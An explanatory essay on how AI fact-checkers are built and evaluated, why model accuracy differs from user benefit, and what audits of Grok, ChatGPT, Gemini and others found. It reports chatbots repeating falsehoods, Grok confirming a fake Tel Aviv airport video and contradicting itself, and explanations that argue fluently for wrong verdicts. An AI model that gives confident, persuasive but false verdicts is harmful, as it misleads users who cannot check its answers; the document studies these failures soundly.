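# Why an accurate AI fact-checker may still fail the people who rely on it

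## What AI fact-checkers do and who relies on them

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement is true. Most fact-checking systems now run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which can read a claim in many languages, search the web and reply in ordinary prose. Some are specialist tools that newsrooms or technology companies build for their own staff. Others are general-purpose chatbots that people also use to check claims.

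Developers normally judge an AI fact-checker by how often its verdicts are right. Its users want to hold fewer mistaken beliefs, or publish fewer errors, than they would without it. Accurate verdicts do not always achieve this, partly because of how the software works and partly because of what its users are trying to decide.

### From a claim to a verdict

According to one meme, a wind turbine could spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as went into building it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) used this claim in an experiment with 208 people, reported in *Show me the evidence*. The claim is a good example for illustrating the usual steps of fact-checking.

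The software first has to find a claim to check. A post may contain a photograph, a joke, a complaint about subsidies and a single sentence that evidence could settle. CheckThat!, a yearly research competition in automated fact-checking, starts its pipeline with this search for check-worthy claims. The next step is to look up whether someone has already checked the claim, as *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) explains. Some systems also break a complex claim into sub-claims. The language model in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) does this, then gathers evidence and writes a justification and a verdict together. The turbine meme credits its line to a professor, so it makes at least two claims: that the professor said this, and that it is true.

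The fact-checker then searches for evidence, which means passages from sources rather than its own words about them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-verifier from Google DeepMind that searches the web for reputable sources and copies out the useful passages word for word. For the turbine claim, the evidence came from two documents. One traced the meme to a real text and restored the part the meme had cut, which said that a badly placed turbine may never generate as much energy as it took to build, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. The other reported that turbines do not take more energy to build than they deliver over their working lives.

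The system compares these passages with the claim and gives a verdict. Here the language model returned "False" with a certainty of 31%, which is low given that both documents seem to support that conclusion. Many verdicts are less clear-cut. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied the answers that Grok, the social network X's AI assistant, gave to users who asked whether a post was true. Of 24,439 posts, Grok judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and it declined to judge 2.1%.

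An AI fact-checker usually writes its explanation last. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) gives the common order as claim detection, evidence retrieval, veracity prediction and explanation generation, so the explanation justifies a verdict the system has already reached. For the turbine claim, one version of the explanation pointed to the shortened quotation and to the energy a turbine produces over its lifetime. That explanation reads well, but in the experiment every explanation agreed with the verdict beside it, even when the verdict was wrong. Errors in earlier steps also carry into later ones. If the search had found only the meme's version of the quotation, the later steps could have run as designed and still produced a clear argument for the wrong verdict.

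### The users and their decisions

An ordinary reader has to decide whether to believe a claim, and perhaps whether to pass it on. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people across the countries surveyed use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call AI their main source. But a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a source is, which is close to asking for a fact-check.

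On X, a user who doubts a post can tag Grok beneath it and ask "is this true?", and a public answer usually appears within seconds. Wack and Warren cite a count of more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges from the first three months after X built Grok into its conversations. Requests to verify something made up 17.8% of them and general requests for information 36.6%. In the sample, 76.8% of users appeared only once. A sample will miss some repeat visits, but many people seem to consult Grok too rarely to learn when its answers are likely to be wrong. Grok judged about as many doubted posts true as false, so a good answer will often have to convince someone that the post they doubted is true.

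Professional fact-checkers decide whether to publish a finding under their organisation's name. In a survey of 141 organisations for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 53.3% had built AI tools into their work. The most common use was research and information gathering, at 77.4%. Over the next three years, 73% expected AI to play a supporting role and 5.8% expected it to lead. The network's code of principles requires members to document and source each check so that others can replicate it. Members therefore could not publish a chatbot's bare verdict, even an accurate one.

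Content raters and moderators work through items in bulk. A moderator decides whether a post needs a warning label. Jain and colleagues recruited raters to read single sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's chatbot, and mark each as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not needing a source. Companies use human ratings like these to test and train AI models, so a rater's mistake can affect answers the rater never sees.

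### What it means to have to rely

Any of these people could in principle check the answer themselves, but they often have to rely on the system because they must make a decision and have no workable way to test the verdict first.

The most obvious obstacle to checking claims oneself is lack of time. Jain and colleagues' first group of raters got through about 25 sentences an hour, or under two and a half minutes each. Many readers also lack the expertise. Few could assess a study of how much energy goes into making a turbine, even with the study open in front of them. Language is a bigger obstacle than English-speaking researchers might expect, because someone who cannot read the original cannot tell whether a summary is faithful to it. Most of the prompts in Bobek and colleagues' sample were not in English, and a third of the people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that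 they do so partly to translate it. Professional fact-checkers have trouble with language too. In the International Fact-Checking Network survey, 36.5% of organisations named poor support for languages other than English as a barrier to using AI.

The last obstacle is access to the source, which may be behind a paywall or never identified to the user. Only 30.4% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or linked to one. Another 59.8% mentioned reports or searches without naming them, and the remaining 9.8% gave only a verdict.

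The design of a fact-checking tool affects how much people have to rely on it. The participants who judged the turbine claim had both documents in the same window and up to five minutes to read them. Someone who sees the same meme on a phone and gets a one-line reply with no source depends on the software far more, even if the claim and the verdict are the same.

### Using chatbots despite known errors

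Interview research suggests that people keep consulting a source even after they have caught it making mistakes. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, brings together two studies of people who use chatbots for news. Northwestern University's Generative AI in the Newsroom initiative interviewed twenty people, all of whom preferred asking an AI to going directly to a publisher, even though they knew the answers were imperfect. The researcher Nick Hagar said that, for most of what they were doing, "the trade-off is worth it for a lot of these folks".

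The other, larger study is *Action, Ease & Personalization*, by Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026) for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI). They interviewed 53 people in the United States and India and watched them use chatbots on a shared screen. Many participants worried about inaccurate or outdated answers, but nobody called this a deal breaker. Participants liked the speed, the absence of advertisements and paywalls, and being able to ask for a simpler or fuller version. Some also felt free to ask a chatbot things they would be embarrassed to ask a person.

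CNTI found that these interviewees did check answers when the stakes were high, as with a question about legal rights, or when an answer contradicted what they already assumed. Checking high-stakes answers is sensible, but people who rely on contradiction as a prompt have no cue to check a wrong answer that fits what they already believe. People also took the presence of a link to a source as assurance and rarely opened it. Some of the Northwestern participants reasoned that if they could trust CNN, they could trust an answer that cited CNN. To verify an answer, several CNTI interviewees asked a second chatbot the same question, which helps only if the two do not share the mistake.

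Both samples are small, and CNTI recruited only people who already used a chatbot every week, which excluded anyone who had given up after a bad answer. In an August 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of the Americans who get news from chatbots said they at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate. A third found it difficult to tell what was true, 24% found it easy, and 42% were not sure. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users in Britain say they click through to links. That figure comes from an Ipsos survey for a publishers' association, which has a commercial interest in the result.

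The trade-off these people describe is reasonable, since a quick answer that is usually right may well be worth having for a minor question. They know that some answers are wrong, but to avoid being misled they would need to know which ones.

### Accuracy, benefit and helpfulness

The research uses three measurements that are easy to confuse. *Model accuracy* is the share of claims on which the system's verdict matches a reference label, usually one that careful human checkers assigned. *Decision benefit* is the share of claims that people judge correctly with the system's help, minus the share that similar people judge correctly alone. *Rated helpfulness* is people's own rating of how helpful the output was.

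Suppose a reader judges ten claims, first alone and then, in a parallel world, with an AI fact-checker.

| Claims | Reader alone | AI verdict | Reader with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | Right | Right | Right |
| Two | Wrong | Right | Wrong: ignores the verdict |
| One | Right | Wrong | Wrong: follows the verdict |
| **Total right** | **8 of 10** | **9 of 10** | **7 of 10** |

The model is 90% accurate, and the reader working alone is 80% accurate. With the model's help, the reader's accuracy falls to 70%, so the decision benefit is minus ten percentage points. The reader might still give the tool five stars because its explanations were clear and it saved an hour of searching.

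The numbers are invented, but ratings and behaviour can also differ in real data. Warren and colleagues gave some participants one of two kinds of written explanation and gave the others only a restatement of the verdict and its certainty. People rated the written explanations as more helpful, at 3.80 and 3.88 out of 5 against 3.32, but how often they followed the AI's advice did not differ reliably between the groups. The experiment had no group that worked without AI, a common gap in studies of this kind, so it cannot show whether or how much the AI improved people's decisions.

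### Reliance and trust

The imaginary reader showed both *over-reliance*, which is following the system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance*, which is rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. In the Warren experiment, participants chose to use the AI's prediction 73.4% of the time when it was correct and 35.7% of the time when it was incorrect. The 35.7% figure measures over-reliance. Participants also chose not to use correct predictions about 27% of the time, which is a mild form of under-reliance because their alternative was to do more research, not to declare the AI mistaken.

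Researchers measure over-reliance in different ways. Jain and colleagues count it only when people do worse on the AI's mistakes than they would have done unaided. This stricter test is reasonable, because a person who would have got the claim wrong anyway is no worse off for agreeing with a wrong verdict.

*Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and resisting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that accepting everything from a highly accurate system does not qualify, even if it produces good results, because the person is merely complying. Appropriate reliance requires some way to tell good verdicts from bad ones, which a person who has to rely on the system lacks.

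Trust is different from reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) follows an older definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when one is uncertain and has something to lose. Researchers measure this attitude with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, so they measure it by observing what people do with advice. For example, someone who first guesses 40, hears the AI suggest 60 and settles on 50 has moved halfway towards the AI's answer.

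Trust and reliance tend to go together, but loosely. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people also rely on a system because it saves time and reduces their workload, and Raees and Papangelis add that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. So although the Reuters Institute finds that only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, a chatbot's errors can still affect some of the other 80%. Some of them never use a chatbot, but others, like the people in the Northwestern interviews, have doubts and use one anyway.

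## What an accuracy score measures and what it leaves out

People who use a chatbot despite their doubts presumably want to know how often it is right. Researchers and developers usually answer with its accuracy score. That score combines mistakes that matter very differently to users, and it depends heavily on which claims were tested.

### The four outcomes of a verdict

A system that must call every claim true or false can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. It can flag a false claim (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative). It can pass a true claim (a true negative) or flag it (a false positive, or false alarm). "Positive" means the system raised a flag, just as a medical test is positive when it detects a disease.

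Accuracy is the share of all claims that a system classifies correctly. It combines the false claims the system flags (true positives) with the true claims it lets pass (true negatives), while other measures count these separately. *Recall* is the share of false claims that the system flags, and *specificity* is the share of true claims that it lets pass. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. If a developer announces that a system catches 90% of false headlines, that figure is its recall, and the system could also be flagging most of the true ones.

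Precision, the share of flagged claims that are actually false, is the most useful measure for readers who see a flag, because they don't know whether the claim is true. Precision depends on how common false claims are. Suppose a platform runs a system over 10,000 posts, 3% of which are false, and the system is right on 90% of the false posts and 90% of the true ones. It would flag 270 false posts and 970 true ones, so only about 22% of its flags would be correct.

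| | Flagged as false | Passed as true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| True posts | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
| **Total** | **1,240** | **8,760** | **10,000** |

Only 270 of the 1,240 flags are correct, so precision is about 22% even though accuracy is 90%. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are so many more true posts to be wrong about. If *p* is the share of posts that are false, the general formula is:

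precision = (recall × *p*) ÷ [recall × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

If half the posts were false, the same system's precision would be 90%. With only 3% false, raising specificity from 90% to 99% would cut the false alarms from 970 to 97 and increase precision to about 74%. A program that passed every post would be 97% accurate on these posts but would miss all the false ones.

The same tool can therefore suit one user and fail another. People who tag Grok beneath a post probably doubt it, and Grok judged about 38% of such posts false. A flag on one of these posts is much more likely to be correct than a flag raised when checking every post on a platform.

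Research test sets often have the opposite imbalance, with more false claims than true ones. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) tested a language model, Qwen3-14B, on 2,554 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. The model judged each claim from memory, first as written and then with the names of people, places and organisations hidden. Hiding the names lowered accuracy from 71.0% to 67.8%, while the share of true claims that the model labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. The model now mostly answered "false", which reduced its accuracy only slightly because 68% of the claims were false.

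Many researchers report *macro-F1* instead to guard against this. F1 combines precision and recall for one label, and macro-F1 averages the result over all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Always answering "false" on Lu and Setiawan's claims gives an accuracy of 68% but a macro-F1 of only about 0.41 out of 1.

### The cost of different mistakes

Accuracy also gives equal weight to missed falsehoods and false alarms. A second, more cautious system checking the same 10,000 posts might flag only 60% of the false ones but pass 99% of the true ones. It would miss 120 falsehoods and raise 97 false alarms, for an accuracy of about 98%. The original system misses 30 falsehoods and raises 970 false alarms, for an accuracy of 90%.

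The cautious system has a far higher accuracy score, but which system does less harm depends on what the posts are about. The two do equal harm if one missed falsehood is as harmful as 9.7 false alarms. For celebrity gossip, a platform would sensibly choose the cautious system to avoid putting warning labels on hundreds of accurate posts. If the posts told people to stop taking their medicine, one missed falsehood might well do more harm than ten false alarms, and the less accurate system would then be the better choice.

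False claims also differ in how much harm they cause, but a fake picture of a moon crater counts as much in an accuracy score as fake footage of a missile strike. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated fakes now make up nearly a quarter of everything the British fact-checking charity checks, and asks how many of them cause harm.

### Unsure, half true and disputed

The four outcomes cover every case only if each claim is either true or false and the system always answers. Real systems sometimes decline to answer, and it is not obvious how to score them when they do.

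NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks online falsehoods, regularly puts false claims to the leading chatbots. The Decoder reports that between August 2024 and August 2025 the chatbots went from declining to answer 31% of the time to never declining, and from repeating the falsehood 18% of the time to 35%. The share of claims they debunked must therefore have risen too, from about 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to companies updating their chatbots to answer more prompts and giving them access to the web. NewsGuard counts both non-responses and false answers as failures, so its failure rate fell from 49% to 35% even though false answers nearly doubled. Whether the chatbots improved depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A fuller score would also have to account for calibration, which is whether a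 system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Partly true claims cause a similar problem. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" through "Half True" to "Pants on Fire". *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy on PolitiFact claims once the researchers had reduced the scale to true and false. On the full scale, accuracy in that study ranged from 10% for "True" claims to 47% for "Mostly True" ones. Someone deciding whether to share a post may not care about the difference between "False" and "Pants on Fire", but they probably do care whether a claim is half true, which true-or-false scoring doesn't show.

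AVeriTeC has four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The last would suit the wind turbine meme, which cut a real quotation short. But researchers often leave out the harder categories. Lu and Setiawan, for example, tested only claims that were plainly supported or refuted, so their accuracy figures cover only the easier claims.

The reference labels are human judgements, and one comparison of human fact-checkers found only 64% agreement. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found the line between "refuted" and "not enough information" ambiguous in every dataset it examined. Some answers counted as model errors are therefore disagreements with the organisation that wrote the label.

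Labels can also go out of date. Lu and Setiawan give the example of the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook treated it as false in April 2020 and removed posts that repeated it, then allowed such posts again in May 2021 as the laboratory-leak hypothesis gained serious attention. The right verdict in 2020 may not match the label in a dataset compiled later.

### How test claims differ from claims in use

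FEVER, the first large test set for automated fact-checking, appeared in 2018. Its claims and the sentences used to check them both came from Wikipedia. One claim was that Telemundo is an English-language television network, which a system could refute by finding a page that described it differently. AVeriTeC improved on this considerably in 2023 by using real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and evidence from the open web.

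A claim enters a dataset like AVeriTeC only because a professional fact-checker has chosen to check it, and fact-checkers tend to choose claims that are prominent, harmful and false. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, collected 20,274 PolitiFact verdicts and found that fewer than 10% of the claims PolitiFact checked in 2021 were true. A system that leans towards "false" will do well on such claims but badly on an ordinary social media feed.

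Glockner and colleagues' main objection was about evidence. They took 100 false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, set aside 25 that did not suit text-based checking, and worked out how fact-checkers had refuted the other 75. The fact-checkers had found evidence directly contradicting the claim in only about 26% of cases. In about two-thirds, they had to trace the claim to its source and show that the source was unreliable or did not support the claim.

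One example was a rumour that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. Nobody had published an article saying that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because there was no reason to write one until the rumour spread. An automated system that only looks for contradicting passages would therefore have found nothing. Fact-checkers refuted the rumour by identifying its mistaken assumption that the vaccines used squalene, an oil that comes from sharks.

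Once a fact-checker publishes an article about a claim, the claim becomes easy to check, because a system can find the article and copy its verdict. Researchers call such an article *leaked evidence*. Glockner and colleagues detected leaked evidence for 69.7% of the 16,244 misinformation claims in MultiFC, a dataset whose evidence came from Google searches. They then trained a language model to predict PolitiFact's verdicts from the search results alone. It scored about 59 out of 100 on claims with leaked evidence and 23 on claims with none detected.

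Later datasets try to prevent this. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) describes QuanTemp++, which was built from searches limited to pages from before the claim, with results from more than 150 fact-checking sites removed. The date limit matters because later news coverage can show whether a claim is true, just as a fact-check can.

Lu and Setiawan measured how much evidence published after a claim helps a fact-checker. They dated AVeriTeC's evidence where they could, then tested Qwen3-14B with all of it and with only the pages they could date to before the claim. Accuracy was 84.4% with all the evidence and 78.2% with only the earlier pages, a difference of 6.3 points before rounding. Part of that difference reflects missing evidence, because they found no earlier pages for more than half of the claims. Among claims that had some,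 the difference was 3.1 points, which is their upper estimate for the effect of hindsight itself. On QuanTemp++, where few pages postdate the claim, there was no measurable difference. The careful construction of that dataset seems to have worked, but many earlier datasets probably make fact-checkers look a few points more accurate than they would have been when the claim was made.

A model can also reproduce an answer from its training data. AVeriTeC's development set contains nothing later than October 2020, and current models were trained on text written years after that. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 901 new claims from the last three months of 2025 and had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, write a fact-check of each from memory. It then compared the evidence in the models' fact-checks with the evidence human fact-checkers had used.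 Depending on the model and the similarity measure, between 17% and 29% of the new claims still looked answerable from older knowledge, since many rumours are variations on old ones.

### What recent models score

This kind of familiarity raised macro-F1 by up to 11 percentage points in He and colleagues' tests and sometimes changed which model came first. When they kept only the claims that none of the six models could answer from memory, every model scored below 56% on macro-F1, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did best. Macro-F1 gives rare labels extra weight, so these scores don't mean that the models were wrong nearly half the time. The filtered claims are also harder than users' typical questions, because people ask about old rumours too. Still, the result is a reasonable guide to how these models handled claims that were actually new, though newer models have since replaced them.

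Web search helps when it finds the right page. DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims, using the full six-point scale. Without search, the standard models had macro-F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score and 0.35 to that of its smaller version. Google's Gemini models did slightly worse with search than without it, and rarely cited a source.

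A large part of the OpenAI models' gain may have come from finding PolitiFact's own answer. GPT-4o with search linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its responses. When DeVerna and colleagues supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, including the verdicts, GPT-4o's score reached 0.90. A tool that reliably found existing fact-checks would be valuable to people asking about rumours that have already been checked. But the experiment provides little evidence about rumours that no one has checked, and the researchers note that they did not test breaking news.

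Other work also suggests that accuracy is limited mainly by the evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, language models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate with passages selected by human annotators than with passages from an automatic search. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes collections built from annotators' evidence as a best case and does not treat them as equivalent to open web search. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) makes the related criticism that the standard benchmarks supply clean and complete evidence. A user's search may return a mix of news reports, old posts and copies of the rumour itself.

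### Weak spots that an average hides

Suppose a chatbot answers 900 questions about text with 95% accuracy and 100 questions about images with 50% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 90.5%, but for someone who only asks about images, it is no more accurate than a coin flip.

Breaking news is one such weak spot. When war broke out between Israel and Iran in June 2025, NewsGuard found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims 28% of the time and gave no answer another 12%. It noted that reliable information was often scarce or slow to arrive. In a study by 22 public broadcasters, journalists found that four AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of their answers. DW, which took part, says this figure held regardless of language. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) quotes the study's finding that the assistants had particular trouble with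 fast-moving stories.

Chatbots can also get facts wrong when those facts change more slowly. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated figures as current, and some described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot that scores well for the country as a whole could therefore badly mislead a user in Scotland or Wales.

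Images are another problem. *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes what happened when Full Fact searched for stills from misleading videos it had already checked. Google's AI summaries failed to recognise that at least ten of the videos were misleading. The videos were said to show events such as the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and an Air India crash.

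The evidence on language is thinner. The broadcasters found no clear difference between languages, while Euronews (2025) cites a test in which the French company Mistral's chatbot repeated falsehoods about France 58% of the time in English and 31% of the time in French. We can learn little from either result about languages with few fact-checkers and little reliable material online, where the results might be worst. Several of the larger tests leave out languages other than English. He and colleagues kept only English claims, and DeVerna and colleagues excluded PolitiFact's Spanish fact-checks, which they could not process reliably.

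Averages over several products can also mislead. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, ten chatbots gave false answers 35% of the time on average, but Euronews reports rates of 10% for Anthropic's Claude, 17% for Gemini and 46% for Perplexity.

### Testing chatbots on falsehoods as they spread

Some organisations study how chatbots respond to current rumours instead of using benchmarks. An early example is *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, published in June 2025 by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation. The lab identified nearly 130,000 posts about the conflict that Grok wrote over four days.

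Its most detailed analysis was of an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, which reached 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before X's users attached a correction, known as a community note, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Sometimes Grok confirmed the damage and denied it within the same minute. It also reported the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times to reject the video but still made some mistakes.

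A benchmark normally records one verdict per claim, but here hundreds of people asked Grok about the same video and got different answers. Most people in the sample of exchanges described earlier appeared only once, so few would have noticed the inconsistency. Grok was consistent, however, when asked whether an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. It replied more than 170 times that it could not verify the claim.

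Two audits from August 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether chatbots have become reliable. In one, Full Fact's reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini just before the fact-check went online and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Grok, ChatGPT and one version of Gemini identified a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real. Grok misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

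Of the 39 entries on the charity's published list, 32 concern pictures or video. Six of the 39 are errors that appeared or persisted after the fact-check came out. Publishing the fact-check often helped. For example, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected its answer. But two versions of Gemini still treated a fake image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as real. Grok dropped an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor.

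OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface, which differs from the ChatGPT most people use, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. The second objection matters because if a model cannot open an image, its answer about that image is a guess. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims on a retest. But the retest came after Full Fact had published its articles, so it cannot show how Gemini would have answered someone on the day the rumour spread.

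The other audit, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), had more favourable results. The American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard to write two English questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had promoted since December 2025. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, and NPR collected results from four search engines.

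The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR used a fairly strict standard, counting an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately in the body and reached the right conclusion. NPR labelled answers that met only some of these conditions "muddled" and counted them as failures. Meta AI's answer, for example, repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and included doubts about it only in the sixth paragraph.

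To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A search engine failed if every relevant result on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, although Google's summaries debunked most of the stories and Microsoft Bing's did not. The standard was lenient towards search engines because one good link counted as a success, even if the user would have clicked on a bad one. This makes the chatbots' lead more impressive. Google said the questions did not represent normal use.

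The two audits conflict less than they first appear to. Full Fact did not say how many answers it assessed, so its 39 errors cannot be turned into an error rate. The rate would be 78% if it assessed 50 answers, but under 1% if it assessed 5,000. In NPR's audit, about a quarter of answers fell short of a proper debunk, and at that rate a newsroom that kept asking questions for five months would also find dozens of errors.

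Most of Full Fact's errors also involved images and video, whereas NPR asked about written stories. Full Fact first asked before its own fact-check existed, but NPR's stories had been circulating for up to seven months and NewsGuard had already written reports on them. As NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains, chatbots begin to cite debunks and reliable reporting as these appear. I therefore expect a chatbot to do better on a rumour that has been around for a while than on a picture that went viral this morning.

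Both audits also tested chatbots almost entirely on falsehoods, so they mainly measured recall. A chatbot that denied everything would have scored perfectly on NPR's questions. Full Fact did record a few cases where a chatbot rejected something true, such as when a version of Gemini dismissed real footage of a market fire as AI-generated. But neither audit can show how often chatbots make this mistake, which accounted for nearly four in five of the flags in the 10,000-post example.

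## How model accuracy turns into user accuracy

Audits like these record a chatbot's answers. Its users' accuracy also depends on which verdicts they accept, so two equally accurate chatbots can leave people with quite different numbers of mistakes. A simple formula describes this relationship.

### The reliance formula

Suppose an AI fact-checker is right about 80 out of 100 claims. Its users reject a few of the correct verdicts and end up right about 72 of those 80 claims. They also notice some of the AI's mistakes and end up right about 10 of the other 20. Altogether they judge 82 claims correctly. In general:

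assisted accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

Here *a* is model accuracy (0.80 in the example), *r* is how often users are right when the AI is right (0.90), and *w* is how often users are right when the AI is wrong (0.50). Measuring *r* and *w* takes an experiment with people, because a benchmark can measure only *a*.

To find the decision benefit, we also need to know how people do on the same claims without the AI. Suppose they would have been right about 60 of the 80 claims and 14 of the 20. The AI then gained them 12 correct judgements and cost them 4, a benefit of eight percentage points. If *r*₀ and *w*₀ are the unaided versions of *r* and *w*:

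decision benefit = *a* × (*r* − *r*₀) − (1 − *a*) × (*w*₀ − *w*)

An AI fact-checker makes users more accurate on average when their gain on claims it gets right exceeds their loss on claims it gets wrong, with each weighted by how common those claims are. High model accuracy helps because the losses then fall on fewer claims.

It is harder for users to beat the AI's own accuracy. Someone who accepts every verdict has an *r* of 1 and a *w* of 0, so their accuracy is simply *a*. To do better, users have to correct more of the AI's mistakes than they introduce by rejecting correct verdicts:

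(1 − *a*) × *w* > *a* × (1 − *r*)

The users in the example corrected 10 of the model's mistakes and introduced 8 of their own, so they reached 82% accuracy with a model that was 80% accurate. They also did better than they would have without the model, so this is *complementary performance*, in which people and AI together are more accurate than either alone.

We can predict little about people's accuracy from how often they follow the AI. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) consider a 70% accurate AI whose users follow 70% of its recommendations on yes-or-no questions. These users are 100% accurate if every recommendation they reject is wrong, but only 40% accurate if every one they reject is correct. Users who cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones and follow 70% at random can expect 58% accuracy, so they would do better to accept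 every recommendation and get 70%.

The more accurate an AI is, the less room users have to improve on it. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people who reject more than a fifth of its recommendations cannot beat it, because only a tenth are wrong and most of their rejections must be mistakes. Small experiments can also mislead, because users may beat the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on seven out of ten recommendations, someone who follows seven at random has about an 18% chance of beating it.

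### An experiment with ChatGPT

Si, Goyal and colleagues measured both *r* and *w* for fact-checking in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They used GPT-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model now several generations old, so their numbers are more useful for showing how the formula works than for judging current chatbots.

Si and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers each judge whether 20 claims were true, as half of them were. The claims were hard because other crowdworkers had written them to fool people, and checking each one took at least two sentences from Wikipedia. The participants were split into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. The others also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, a ChatGPT explanation that included its verdict, both the paragraphs and the explanation, or ChatGPT arguments for and against the claim. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

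| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Explanation | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia passages | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Two-sided explanation | 0.73 | 0.56 | about 0.69 |
| Passages and explanation | 0.87 | 0.43 | about 0.77 |

The last two overall figures come from applying the formula, and the other three from Si and colleagues. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the verdict in the ordinary explanation, even for the groups that did not see it.

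For every 100 claims, the explanations added about 20 correct judgements (0.78 × 0.26) and removed about 3 (0.22 × 0.14). The formula predicts a benefit of 17 points, and the measured benefit was 15. The two probably differ because 78% is ChatGPT's accuracy on all 200 claims, while each participant saw a random 20.

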